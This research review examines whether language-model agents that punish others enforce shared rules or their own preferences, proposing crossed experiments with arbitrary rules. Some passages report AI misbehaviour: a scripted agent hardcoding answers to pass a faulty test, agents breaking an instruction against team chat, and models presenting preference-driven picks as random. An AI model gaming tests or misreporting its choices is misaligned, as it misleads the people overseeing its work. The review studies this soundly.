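The results of Zhou and colleagues leave open the same explanations as those of Liu and colleagues, but another part of the Zhou study used a method that could have helped separate them. Models rated how willing they were to donate, volunteer or recycle, and adding a mandatory rule to the prompt raised these ratings more consistently than adding payments, moral appeals or comparisons with other people. The researchers did not add a rule to the punishment game. If the prompt had said that the group entitles the divider to keep 20 dollars, a model enforcing the group's norm should have stopped punishing 20:10 splits, while a model acting on its own dislike should have continued.

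### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* has seven copies of a model play a public goods game together for 15 rounds, so an agent can profit from reforming the others, unlike an observer who never meets the same players again. In each round, every agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend a token to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away.

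The design follows a human experiment that Gürerk and colleagues published in 2006. These are the human results and those for five of the nine model versions:

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
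| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |

Llama 3.3 contributed about as much as people did and almost always chose the group with sanctions, but it gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Anyone who measured only punishment would conclude that GPT-4o enforces nothing, when it may have been using rewards to enforce a norm of contributing.

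Most of the seven explanations could account for these sanctions. The prompts state no norm, so the agents would have to infer one from how others play. A dislike of free-riding would produce the same sanctions. So would a concern for equality, because high contributors earn less than low contributors in the same group, and rewarding high contributors or punishing low ones narrows the gap. The agents could also be acting for their own gain. If all seven are in the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to every member, so an agent that spends 1 token on punishment recovers it if the target contributes 5 more tokens in the next round. Only personal retaliation would be hard to carry out, because the software shuffles the agents' numbers every round.

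Both groups seem to have received an extra 20 tokens, so these tokens would not have been a reason to join the group with sanctions. The paper's main text mentions them for members of that group, but its example data show the other group receiving them too. The reported earnings also fit this, since the o1-mini agents averaged almost 40 tokens a round and would have averaged less than 30 if only the group with sanctions had received the extra tokens.

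The agents also explained their decisions, and GPT-4o sorted these explanations into categories, which could overlap. Among models whose cooperation grew over time, 85% of the explanations for sanctions mentioned encouraging cooperation, 35% mentioned morality, 21% the agent's own payoff and 7.5% social norms. The low figure for norms is weak evidence against norm enforcement, because an agent would write about encouraging cooperation both if it were upholding a norm and if it wanted the other agents' tokens.

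### Personal strategies and community rules

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating rule from preference, because each agent's prompt states both. The agents play villagers who fish from a shared lake. In each round they decide how hard to fish, whether to punish another villager and what rule to propose for the community, and then they vote on the proposals. Every prompt contains the community policy that won the last vote and the agent's personal strategy, which might begin as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do".

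Unfortunately, the punishment prompt has the agent use "both your personal belief and the community policy" to decide whether to punish villagers who violate "these standards". An agent that punishes a heavy fisher may be applying either standard, or may just be obeying an instruction that mentions punishing violators. It also benefits if the others leave more fish in the lake. Agents revise their personal strategies each round after reading the policy, so the two texts may become more alike over time.

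The published results cover how long communities of language-model agents last, not how often the agents punish or whom they punish. When fish were plentiful, communities of DeepSeek-R1 agents often survived to the 50-round limit, while those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds. An experimenter could use the same simulation to study motives by fixing an agent's personal strategy and the policy so that they conflict, removing the reference to personal belief from the punishment prompt, and recording which villagers the agent punishes.

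### Why more cooperation is not evidence of norm enforcement

Gupta and colleagues also tested their simulation with simple rule-based programs instead of language models. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster. This is evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't show why a language model would punish. A villager who loses 10 points for overfishing has the same reason to fish less whether the punisher cares about the rule, wants more fish or is following orders.

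*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) had eight Llama 3 agents eat out in groups and split the bill, which tempts each diner to order the expensive meal. Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy, so the agents that punished others were following instructions. "Moralists", for example, order the cheap meal and punish anyone who orders the expensive one or fails to punish those who do. "Reluctant cooperators" order the expensive meal until someone punishes them. After each meal, a formula set the probability that an agent would switch to the strategy of a more successful one.

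The agents followed their assigned strategies very reliably. When punishment was fixed to take three or six times as much from its target as from the punisher, strategies that combined cooperation with punishment displaced reluctant cooperation. When the model chose the amounts, reluctant cooperation took over. Each of the six conditions was simulated only once, so the details may not replicate. Still, punishment seems to have raised cooperation among agents that punished because their prompts told them to.

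The strategies come from a model in Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Punishment can make almost any behaviour advantageous, including the wasteful contributions in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues. It can therefore spread the punishers' own preferences just as well as it can spread a norm.

Cooperation can also grow without punishment. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Vallinder and Hughes showed in 2024 that various norms can emerge among language-model agents through repeated interaction and selection over generations. If selection favours agents with high scores, cooperation may spread just because it raises scores. In a robustness check in the same paper, Llama 3.3 still contributed more than 18 of its 20 tokens when punishment did a third of the damage or cost three times as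 much, which suggests that the threat of punishment wasn't keeping its contributions high.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that imitation, strategic incentives and shared expectations can all lead to the same cooperation. They ran a public goods game without fines on four small models. In some runs, they privately asked each agent after every round what contribution it considered typical and what contribution it considered socially acceptable. The agents could see their own earlier answers when they next chose how much to contribute. These questions alone raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of 10, depending on the model.

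Conversely, punishment that fails to raise cooperation might still be meant to enforce a norm. Bin Tareaf ran a public goods game with the payoffs Herrmann and colleagues used. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on it. Those models may have punished the wrong agents, or the targets may not have understood what the punishment was for. Neither explanation would show what the punishers were responding to.

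### Newer models and models that never punish

Most of the punishment rates above come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-V3, which all came out before 2025. There is no good reason to assume that their successors punish at the same rates. Bin Tareaf's study from August 2026 includes newer models, such as some from the Qwen3 family, but all twelve of its models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so they are a poor guide to the largest models.

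The study also raises an explanation missing from the list of seven. Famous games appear in the text that models learn from, so a model may simply be repeating the published result. To test this, Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of 100 points and both get nothing if the second player refuses. In the altered version, the second player gets 40 points for refusing, so a player who wants points should refuse any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason set its cut-off at 40. Researchers often count refusing a low offer as punishment, but a model that refuses without regard to the payoffs may be repeating what it learned in training rather than punishing.

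Two of the Qwen3 models never punished anyone in the public goods game, but they may still have recognised free-riding as a breach. In the formula, an agent with w_n = 3 cares about the rule but does not punish when the cost is 4. A model may also prefer to reward those who comply, as GPT-4o did, or its training may have made it reluctant to harm anyone.

An experimenter can test whether a model recognises a norm by asking it to judge actions without involving punishment. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a player's action as good or bad, given the reputations of the players in a three-player game. The researchers repeated each case 50 times. If a model consistently labels free-riding as bad but never punishes, it can identify which acts deserve disapproval, and something else must explain why it doesn't punish.

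The label might still reflect the model's own taste rather than the group's norm. Muralidharan and colleagues get closer to Bicchieri's definition by asking agents separately what is typical and what is socially acceptable. On average, agents later adjusted their contributions toward both answers, and somewhat more toward what they had called acceptable. But the questions also changed how much the agents contributed, and questions about norms could change how much an agent punishes too. With language models, the experimenter can easily avoid this by copying the agent just before it decides, asking one copy the questions, and letting the other choose whether to punish without seeing them.

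## Set the rule against the enforcer's preference

Asking a model what is acceptable can show that it recognises a norm, but not that it uses the norm to choose whom to punish. Testing that requires a crossed design, in which the rule and the enforcer's preference conflict in some trials. None of the punishment games above used one, although adding one sentence to the prompt would have been enough in some of them.

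Suppose several agents maintain a shared calendar of events. Some write dates with the day first (5 March) and others with the month first (March 5). Readers understand both equally well, so a rule about the format would be arbitrary. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Measure which format the enforcer prefers when its instructions contain no rule.
2. Toss a coin to decide whether the calendar's rules forbid day-first or month-first dates, and tell every agent that all of them have received the same rule.
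3. Show the enforcer a target that enters a day-first date and, in a separate trial, a target that enters a month-first date.
4. Make the enforcer an observer whom the entry does not affect. It has 10 points and can spend 1 of them to take 3 from the target, or do nothing.
5. Reverse the rule halfway through the run and announce the change to everyone.
6. In some trials, have the enforcer itself enter a forbidden date.

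The same enforcer sees both date formats under both rules, so the format it likes is sometimes forbidden and the format it dislikes is sometimes allowed. An enforcer that follows the norm will punish whichever format the rule forbids, while one that follows its preference will punish the format it dislikes, even when the rule requires it. The enforcer gains nothing from the target's loss and has no reason to retaliate.

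The announcement in step 2 helps create the expectations that a norm requires. The prompt should also state that the other agents follow the rule and expect the same of each other. It should not tell the enforcer to punish violations, because the experiment would then measure obedience.

Punishing should have a small cost for the enforcer. With no cost, the enforcer may punish for almost any reason, and with a high cost, it may never punish and the rule will seem not to matter. The punishment rate can also reach its maximum. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents without individual personas punished 100% of the time, so neither a rule nor a preference could have raised the rate. A short pilot can identify a cost at which the enforcer punishes in some trials and not in others.

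### Measured and prompted preferences

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by offering it many pairs of options and fitting a score to each option that predicts the model's choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used such pairs to argue that language models have coherent values. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices less hypothetical by requiring 20 models to carry out whichever task they picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Several models also favoured an option because of its position in the prompt, so a model that always picks the date format listed first could appear to prefer that format.

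*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) guards against this by showing every pair in both orders, labeling the options with random letters, varying the wording and repeating each question. *Social Priors* (2026) also lets the model decline both options and treats declining as the zero point of the scale. For the calendar, a zero point would distinguish an enforcer that dislikes day-first dates from one that is happy with either format but slightly prefers month-first dates.

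An experimenter should give one model many pairs of acts, such as two date formats, two heading styles and two ways of ordering a list. If a coin toss sets the rule for each pair, the rule will forbid the act the model likes in some pairs and the act it dislikes in others. Comparing a model that likes day-first dates with one that dislikes them would work less well, because models differ in many other ways too. Two models' preferences may also be too similar for this comparison. When Wang and colleagues ranked types of question by how much each model liked answering them, the rankings of two models typically correlated at about 0.79.

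An agent may prefer to do something itself without preferring that others do it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give a reason to check whether a preference extends that far. They measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer favoured the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well, the judges favoured the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

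If an enforcer's preference has no effect on its punishments, the rule may have overridden the preference, or the preference may affect only what the enforcer picks in the choice task. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by running trials without a rule. If the enforcer punishes day-first dates more than month-first dates when neither is forbidden, its preference affects its punishments, and the experimenter can then see whether a rule changes that.

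Other behaviour is more sensitive to preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate context, they asked them to choose between two activities at random on behalf of a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher, while mostly presenting the choice as random. In another task, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

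The grading task is close to a test of rule against preference, since an agent judges the work of others under a rule to ignore its own loyalties. The two agents' results differed, which suggests that an experimenter should not expect one answer for all models. Asking the enforcer about its preferences in a separate context, as Betley and colleagues did, keeps it from punishing merely to be consistent with its answer.

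Experimenters can write a preference into the prompt (for example, "You find day-first dates ugly") instead of measuring one. This lets them assign preferences at random, which is impossible with measured ones. But a prompted preference is also an instruction, so when it conflicts with the rule, the trial may show only which of the two sentences the model gives more weight. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that such a sentence could also influence the model much more than any preference it already has.

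Prompted preferences are still useful for checking the experiment. If an enforcer prompted to strongly dislike one format punishes both formats equally, the design probably can't detect preferences, and a null result for measured preferences is little evidence that they have no effect. An experimenter who can retrain the model has a third option: train some copies to favour one format and some the other. The experimenter can then assign preferences at random without putting an instruction in the prompt, although the training may change more than the preference.

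### Why arbitrary rules help

Most rules people care about are hard to use in a crossed design. A ban on deceptive advertising, for example, probably matches the model's preference. The reversed rule would require deception, and a model that refused to enforce it might still enforce nearly any other rule.

A rule about date formats has neither problem. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call such rules "silly rules", meaning that no other agent gets any direct material benefit when one agent follows them. Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers, although most of this appears to make no difference to how well an arrow works. One man made much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others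 mocked him, and he did not socialise with the rest of the village. Since his arrows did them no material harm, their mockery is fairly good evidence of a norm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why groups might benefit from silly rules. In their simulations, each member of a group of 100 either always punishes violations as a bystander or never does. Membership is worthwhile only if more than half are punishers, but members have to estimate the proportion from what they see. Silly rules give them more bystanders to observe without putting anything important at risk. In one setup, 60% of members were punishers, but members were unsure whether enough others would punish. When 90% of interactions concerned silly rules, about three quarters of these groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members remaining on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When only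 40% were punishers, so that leaving was the right decision, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Both benefits depended on silly rules taking little effort to enforce.

The members of these groups use silly rules much as an experimenter would, to learn whether a bystander enforces rules at all. But in the simulation, by assumption, anyone who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones. Whether language models do the same is an open question, and an experimenter has to test it by running the same design with important rules.

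*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that had to learn enforcement from scratch. The agents, which were not language models, began by acting at random in a simulated world and gradually adjusted their behaviour to earn more reward. Eight at a time, from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous and, after 100 time steps, reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from its target.

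Some populations of agents had no rule. In a second set, an agent that ate a poisonous berry then looked a different colour to the other agents, and any agent that hit it with the beam while it was marked gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In a third set, the same happened to agents that ate one kind of harmless berry.

Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after the meal. With a rule against eating it, they first learned to punish and then to avoid the berry that got them punished. Populations that also had the pointless taboo earned more in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice at punishing, since chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, whereas complying with a taboo means learning to recognise one particular berry. They also placed each agent in an otherwise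 empty room with a marked player, and those that had trained with the extra taboo were more inclined to punish that player.

The harmless berry gave as many points as any other edible berry, so the agents had no reason of their own to want others to avoid it. They punished those who ate it only because of the rule. This shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule without already disliking what it forbids. They may not have cared about the rule itself, though, because they received 15 points for each correct punishment. By the definitions used here, they enforced the rule for gain. A language-model enforcer that gives up 1 point to punish and gets nothing back has no such incentive.

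The change of colour also made the agents' task easier than the calendar enforcer's should be, because they could punish any marked player without knowing which berry it had eaten. If a prompt calls a date a "violation", an enforcer may react to that word without comparing the date with the rule. The prompt should show only the rule and the entry.

Results for arbitrary rules may not carry over to moral ones. An enforcer might apply a rule about dates because it has no strong view about them, yet ignore a rule that permits deceptive advertising, as many people would want it to. It therefore makes sense to start with arbitrary rules, where a conflict with the enforcer's preference is harmless, and then repeat the experiment with rules that matter more, such as whether posts must disclose a sponsor.

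### Stated and learned rules

The simplest way to give the enforcer a rule is to write it in the prompt, but the wording needs some care because models treat written rules differently. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Some models treated a regulation as binding, while others weighed it against costs, deadlines and what the user wanted. Naming a penalty could lead a model to weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule, instead of treating the rule as a prohibition. That study was about agents that might break rules, not agents that punish others for breaking them, but the same could well happen to an enforcer. It might take "day-first dates cost 3 points" to mean that an agent may use day-first dates if it gives up 3 points.

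The prompts for the trials without a rule also need careful wording. In the human experiments of *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants learned only that an act, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable. People then passed the information along a chain, increasingly as bare commands like "Don't eat the purple berries!", and by the fourth generation participants inferred that the act was forbidden and deserved punishment. A language model might make the same inference from a formatting tip, so a no-rule prompt that includes "Use month-first dates" probably contains a rule.

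Real agents will often have to learn a group's rules by watching. If an agent punishes others under a rule nobody told it, its behavior is harder to dismiss as mere obedience, but it may have learned the wrong rule. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joined two other agents to discuss hard multiple-choice questions. The group followed one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Whenever the newcomer broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." and withheld their reasoning, which gave it a good reason to work out the norm.

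Newcomers that could only look back at their last ten discussions mostly failed, even with the help of a frontier model. They did better with an added component that inferred the norm and edited their messages to fit it, but they also copied individual members' habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm required one symbol, but the component concluded that every message needed that symbol, another symbol and two specific words. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave members wasteful habits, like writing a sonnet before answering. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective, and their accuracy and compliance with the real norm both fell steeply.

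The newcomers did not punish anyone, but the same mistake would matter in an enforcer. An agent that mistook one member's sonnets for a norm might fine everyone who left them out. Its fines would not match the actual rule, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it was pursuing a preference for sonnets. Before the punishment trials, the experimenter should ask a copy of each enforcer to state the rule, and separately analyse any enforcer whose copy gets it wrong.

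### Inferring a shared rule from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give a mathematical account of how an observer can separate a group's rules from its members' desires. It assumes that each agent pursues its own rewards but that all may be following a common set of norms. An agent's effective reward is what it gains from an action, minus the expected cost of breaking any norm it believes in. Actions with higher effective value are more likely. An observer who sees an action can then update the odds that a norm exists:

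new odds = old odds × P(action if the norm exists) / P(action if it does not).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a village forbids picking apples on someone else's land. It sees a hungry villager walk past a neighbour's apples. A hungry villager would leave the apples 95% of the time if the norm existed, but only 10% of the time if it didn't. Leaving them is 9.5 times as likely under the norm, so the observer's belief in the norm rises from 10% to 51%. A second hungry villager who leaves the apples raises it to 91%. If the villagers disliked apples and would leave them 90% of the time even without a norm, leaving them would be only 1.06 times as likely under the norm, and the observer would learn almost nothing.

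This is also why a crossed design needs trials where the rule and the enforcer's preference conflict. Restraint is evidence of a norm only when the agent wanted to do otherwise. For punishment to be evidence of norm enforcement, the enforcer must have had no objection of its own to the behavior it punished.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world with orchards and a river. A learner observed three experienced agents that followed up to five norms, such as a duty to clean the river, and considered 68 possible norms. When all five were active, it had on average identified 83% of them after 300 time steps, but only 32% of the norms it inferred were real. Some of its errors came from overlapping rules, and others from treating actions as forbidden when they were absent for unrelated reasons. For example, it inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was more than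 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty and so it never saw agents move in those conditions.

Their agents never punished each other, but an observer could apply the same reasoning to sanctions. If several enforcers with different preferences all punish day-first dates, a shared rule explains this better than their preferences do. The inference fails when the enforcers are copies of one model, because they also share preferences. Different models can have similar preferences too, which weakens the inference. An experimenter who assigns the rule avoids this problem, because the enforcers' preferences stay the same when the rule changes.

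### Reversing the rule and repeating trials

The cleanest way to compare rules is to run separate trials in which the enforcer has no memory of earlier ones, so one decision cannot influence the next. But an enforcer on a real platform would have a history, and testing how it reacts when a rule changes requires a longer run.

An enforcer that keeps applying the old rule after the reversal may prefer that rule, but it may also have failed to take in the new one. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that this can easily happen. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether answers to medical questions met a criterion, then reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria,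 so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

More recent judges did much better in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). When a safety policy became more lenient, their verdicts almost always moved in the right direction. But the judges also changed some verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. The reversed rule should therefore differ from the original as little as possible, ideally by swapping "day" and "month".

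If the enforcer is slow to adopt the new rule, two further checks can help explain why. The experimenter can ask a copy of the enforcer which format the calendar now forbids. A wrong answer means the enforcer has not understood the change. The experimenter can also reverse the rule in both directions, with half of the runs starting with a ban on the format the enforcer dislikes and half ending with one. If the enforcer is just continuing a pattern from its earlier decisions, it should be equally slow in both directions. If its preference is responsible, it should adopt a ban on the disliked format quickly and a ban on the liked format slowly or not at all.

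### The enforcer's own breach, and rewards

Getting the enforcer to break the rule is tricky, because a model that knows the rule may comply. One way is to have it copy an organiser's announcement word for word, including a date in the forbidden format. Another agent then points out the date. The enforcer can spend 1 point to correct the date, spend the point to punish the agent that complained, or leave the date as it is.

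An enforcer that corrects forbidden dates in either format is treating the rule as binding on itself, while one that corrects only the format it dislikes is enforcing its own preference. The organiser's request gives the enforcer an excuse to leave the date alone, so a failure to correct it is weaker evidence than a correction.

In at least part of the experiment, the enforcer should also be able to reward the target by spending 1 point to give it 3, because some agents, like Llama 3.3 in the public goods game above, reward far more than they punish. A norm enforcer might then reward whichever format the rule requires, while an enforcer with a preference would reward the format it likes. Enforcers may punish less when they can also reward, so the versions with and without rewards need separate analysis.

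### A worked estimate

The following invented numbers show how often enforcers punish act A (for example, writing a day-first date) in 200 trials of each kind.

| | Rule forbids A | Rule allows A | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer dislikes A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Enforcer likes A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Effect of the preference | 0.20 | 0.20 | |

The rule effect is the average of the two differences between columns:

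½ × [(0.80 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.10)] = 0.50.

The preference effect is the average of the two differences between rows:

½ × [(0.80 − 0.60) + (0.30 − 0.10)] = 0.20.

Forbidding the act raises the punishment rate by 50 percentage points, while the enforcer's dislike of it raises the rate by 20, so these enforcers respond mainly to the rule. But they still punish an allowed act 30% of the time when they dislike it, which on a real platform would mean many false reports. They also punish 10% of the time when the act is allowed and they don't dislike it. Perhaps some enforcers misread the rule, or punish just because the option is there.

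To see how precise the estimates are, take a punishment rate p from 200 independent trials. Its variance is p(1 − p)/200. Adding this up for the four cells gives 0.0035, and each effect is half of a sum and difference of the four rates, so its standard error is

½ × √0.0035 ≈ 0.03.

This is too optimistic if the trials come in runs, because an enforcer that punished once may be more likely to do so again. Suppose each run has 20 trials, all in the same cell, and decisions within a run have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the standard error rises to about 0.05. The 200 trials in a cell give only as much information as about 69 independent trials. The 95% confidence intervals become roughly 0.40 to 0.60 for the rule and 0.10 to 0.30 for the preference, so both still exclude zero.

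Reversing the rule midway through each run recovers much of the lost precision, because an enforcer's general readiness to punish cancels out when the experimenter compares trials under the two rules within that run. With the same correlation, the standard error of the rule effect would return to about 0.03 if decisions before the reversal don't influence those after it.

Running more trials doesn't make up for testing too few rules or models. If all 800 trials use one model and one pair of date formats, the standard error applies only to that model and that pair. To draw a conclusion about arbitrary rules in general, an experimenter needs many pairs of acts and should calculate the uncertainty from how much the effects vary between pairs.

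### Enforcers that apply only the rules they like

In the table, the rule has the same effect whether or not the enforcer dislikes the act. When the two effects differ, statisticians speak of an interaction. Here is a second invented set of rates:

| | Rule forbids A | Rule allows A | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer dislikes A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Enforcer likes A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

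These enforcers apply the rule almost exclusively when it forbids something they dislike. The rule effect is 0.80 in those cases and 0.10 in the others, so the interaction is 0.70. The average rule effect is 0.45, almost the same as before, and someone who looked only at the average would conclude that these enforcers largely follow the rule. Such an agent would be hard to catch on a real platform because nearly every sanction it imposes is accurate, so the owner would have to look for the violations it ignores.

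An interaction can also be negative, because some enforcers may punish anything they dislike and consult the rule only about acts they don't mind. But it may also be negative only because the punishment rate has little room to rise. If an enforcer already punishes a disliked act 90% of the time when the rule allows it, a ban can add at most 10 percentage points.

Estimating the interaction as precisely as the rule effect takes four times as many trials. In the first example, the interaction is zero, but its standard error is about 0.10 when trials come in runs of 20 within a single cell, twice that of either main effect. The data would be compatible with an interaction anywhere from −0.20 to 0.20. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. The example has none in percentage points, but the same ban multiplies the odds of punishment by 9.3 for enforcers that dislike the act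 and by 13.5 for those that like it. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the data.

Even a large positive interaction can arise without selective enforcement. The enforcer might have two separate motives, neither sufficient alone, like the agent that reported the vitamin post only when the ban and the votes together outweighed what it would lose by reporting. If it had little enough to lose by punishing, such an enforcer would start to punish forbidden acts that it likes, while a selective enforcer would still let them pass.

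## Rule out wording, audience, group membership and other confounds

Setting the rule by coin toss keeps it independent of the enforcer's preference, but an enforcer that punishes whatever the rule forbids may still not care about the rule. It may punish because it thinks someone is watching, because it was instructed to report violations, or because it has guessed what the experiment is about. Each of these would produce the same punishment rates as norm enforcement. Conversely, an enforcer that misread the prompt or never saw the violation can appear to follow its own preference.

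### Wording, targets and unreadable answers

Teo ran the public goods game with a punishment stage on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To check whether models react to the word "punishment" itself, Teo gave one sanction four different names. The cost and the effect were the same under every name. These are the average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens, for four of the sizes:

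| Model size | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7B | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14B | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The names mattered, but harsher ones did not consistently lower contributions. The 14B model contributed almost twice as much under "punishment" as under "points", and Teo notes that the wording also changed whom the models punished. An experimenter who uses a single name could mistake a reaction to that name for a preference. Experimenters can avoid this by using several names equally often under each rule and reporting the rule's effect for each name.

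Three of the six model sizes mostly punished high contributors. For each extra token a player contributed, it received 0.62 more units of punishment at 1.5B, 0.54 at 7B and 0.41 at 14B. The effect was close to zero at 0.5B and 3B. At 32B, each extra token brought 0.25 fewer units, so the largest model tended to punish low contributors more.

Revenge doesn't explain these models' antisocial punishment well, though antisocial punishment in people often looks like revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. The 1.5B and 14B models also punished high contributors in round 1, before they had received any punishment, with slopes of 1.41 and 1.04. The 7B model first punished low contributors and only later switched.

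Missing information may explain these results more simply than revenge or a dislike of generosity. The punishment prompt in Teo's appendix lists what each member put in the pot and what a sanction costs, but it omits the pot's purpose and any record of earlier punishments. A model that saw only this text could not know that high contributors help the group, and it could not retaliate. Before inferring a motive from such results, an experimenter should put the rules and the history in every prompt and ask a copy of the enforcer which player did most for the group.

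Punishment also failed to raise cooperation among Teo's models. Adding a punishment stage lowered their final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12. Punishing the wrong players could explain only part of this, because the 32B model punished low contributors more and contributions still did not rise.

Finally, when Teo's software could not find a number in a model's answer, it recorded a punishment of zero. Teo treats the amounts as lower bounds and expects little effect on the slopes. Teo is probably right about the slopes' direction, but not about their size. If a share *u* of the answers is unreadable at random, the measured slope is (1 − *u*) times the true one. With a quarter of answers lost, a true slope of −0.33 would appear as −0.25.

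The error is worse if it depends on the target. Suppose a model writes a long justification whenever it punishes a free-rider and then doesn't answer in the required format. Those punishments disappear from the data, and the model seems to punish only cooperators. The experimenter should count unreadable answers as missing and report how many there were under each rule and for each kind of target.

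### Audience

An enforcer that punishes only to look upright will follow the rule even after a reversal if its audience disapproves of rule-breaking. To detect this, the experimenter has to change who is watching.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) randomly varied what a peer said and whether an auditor was mentioned across 420 teams of AI agents. Each team had three copies of one of seven models and a scripted fourth member. The three copies worked on separate coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so honest code could not pass them all. Depending on the team, the scripted peer posted in the team chat that it had cheated by hardcoding the answer needed to pass the faulty test, posted that it had left the test failing and explained why, or posted nothing. Half of the teams read that a human auditor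 reviewed the chat.

Some agents mentioned a teammate's cheating in their final reports to the user, although nobody had asked them to. In teams with a cheating peer, 31.0% of agents did so when they had been told of the auditor and 29.0% when they had not. The differences between models were far larger. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 96.7% of reports when told of the auditor and 90.0% when not, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 86.7% either way. The other five models mentioned it in 0% to 20% of reports. Researchers who used different models with and without an audience could easily mistake this variation for an audience effect.

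The small difference between 31.0% and 29.0% leaves open whether audiences matter. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.57 to 3.42, so the auditor could have cut the odds of reporting by almost half or more than tripled them. The agents reported the peer to the user, who was present in both conditions, so the experiment tested whether it matters to add one more observer, an auditor who reviewed the chat. To test whether agents sanction peers because they want to look upright, an experimenter would have to hide the sanction itself, as Crockett and colleagues did with people.

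The sentence about the auditor also raised the share of agents that discussed their tasks in the chat from 3.2% to 6.3%, even though the instructions forbade it. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents saw the monitored chat as an official place to raise problems. A good control would be a sentence of similar length that mentions the chat log but doesn't mention anyone reading it.

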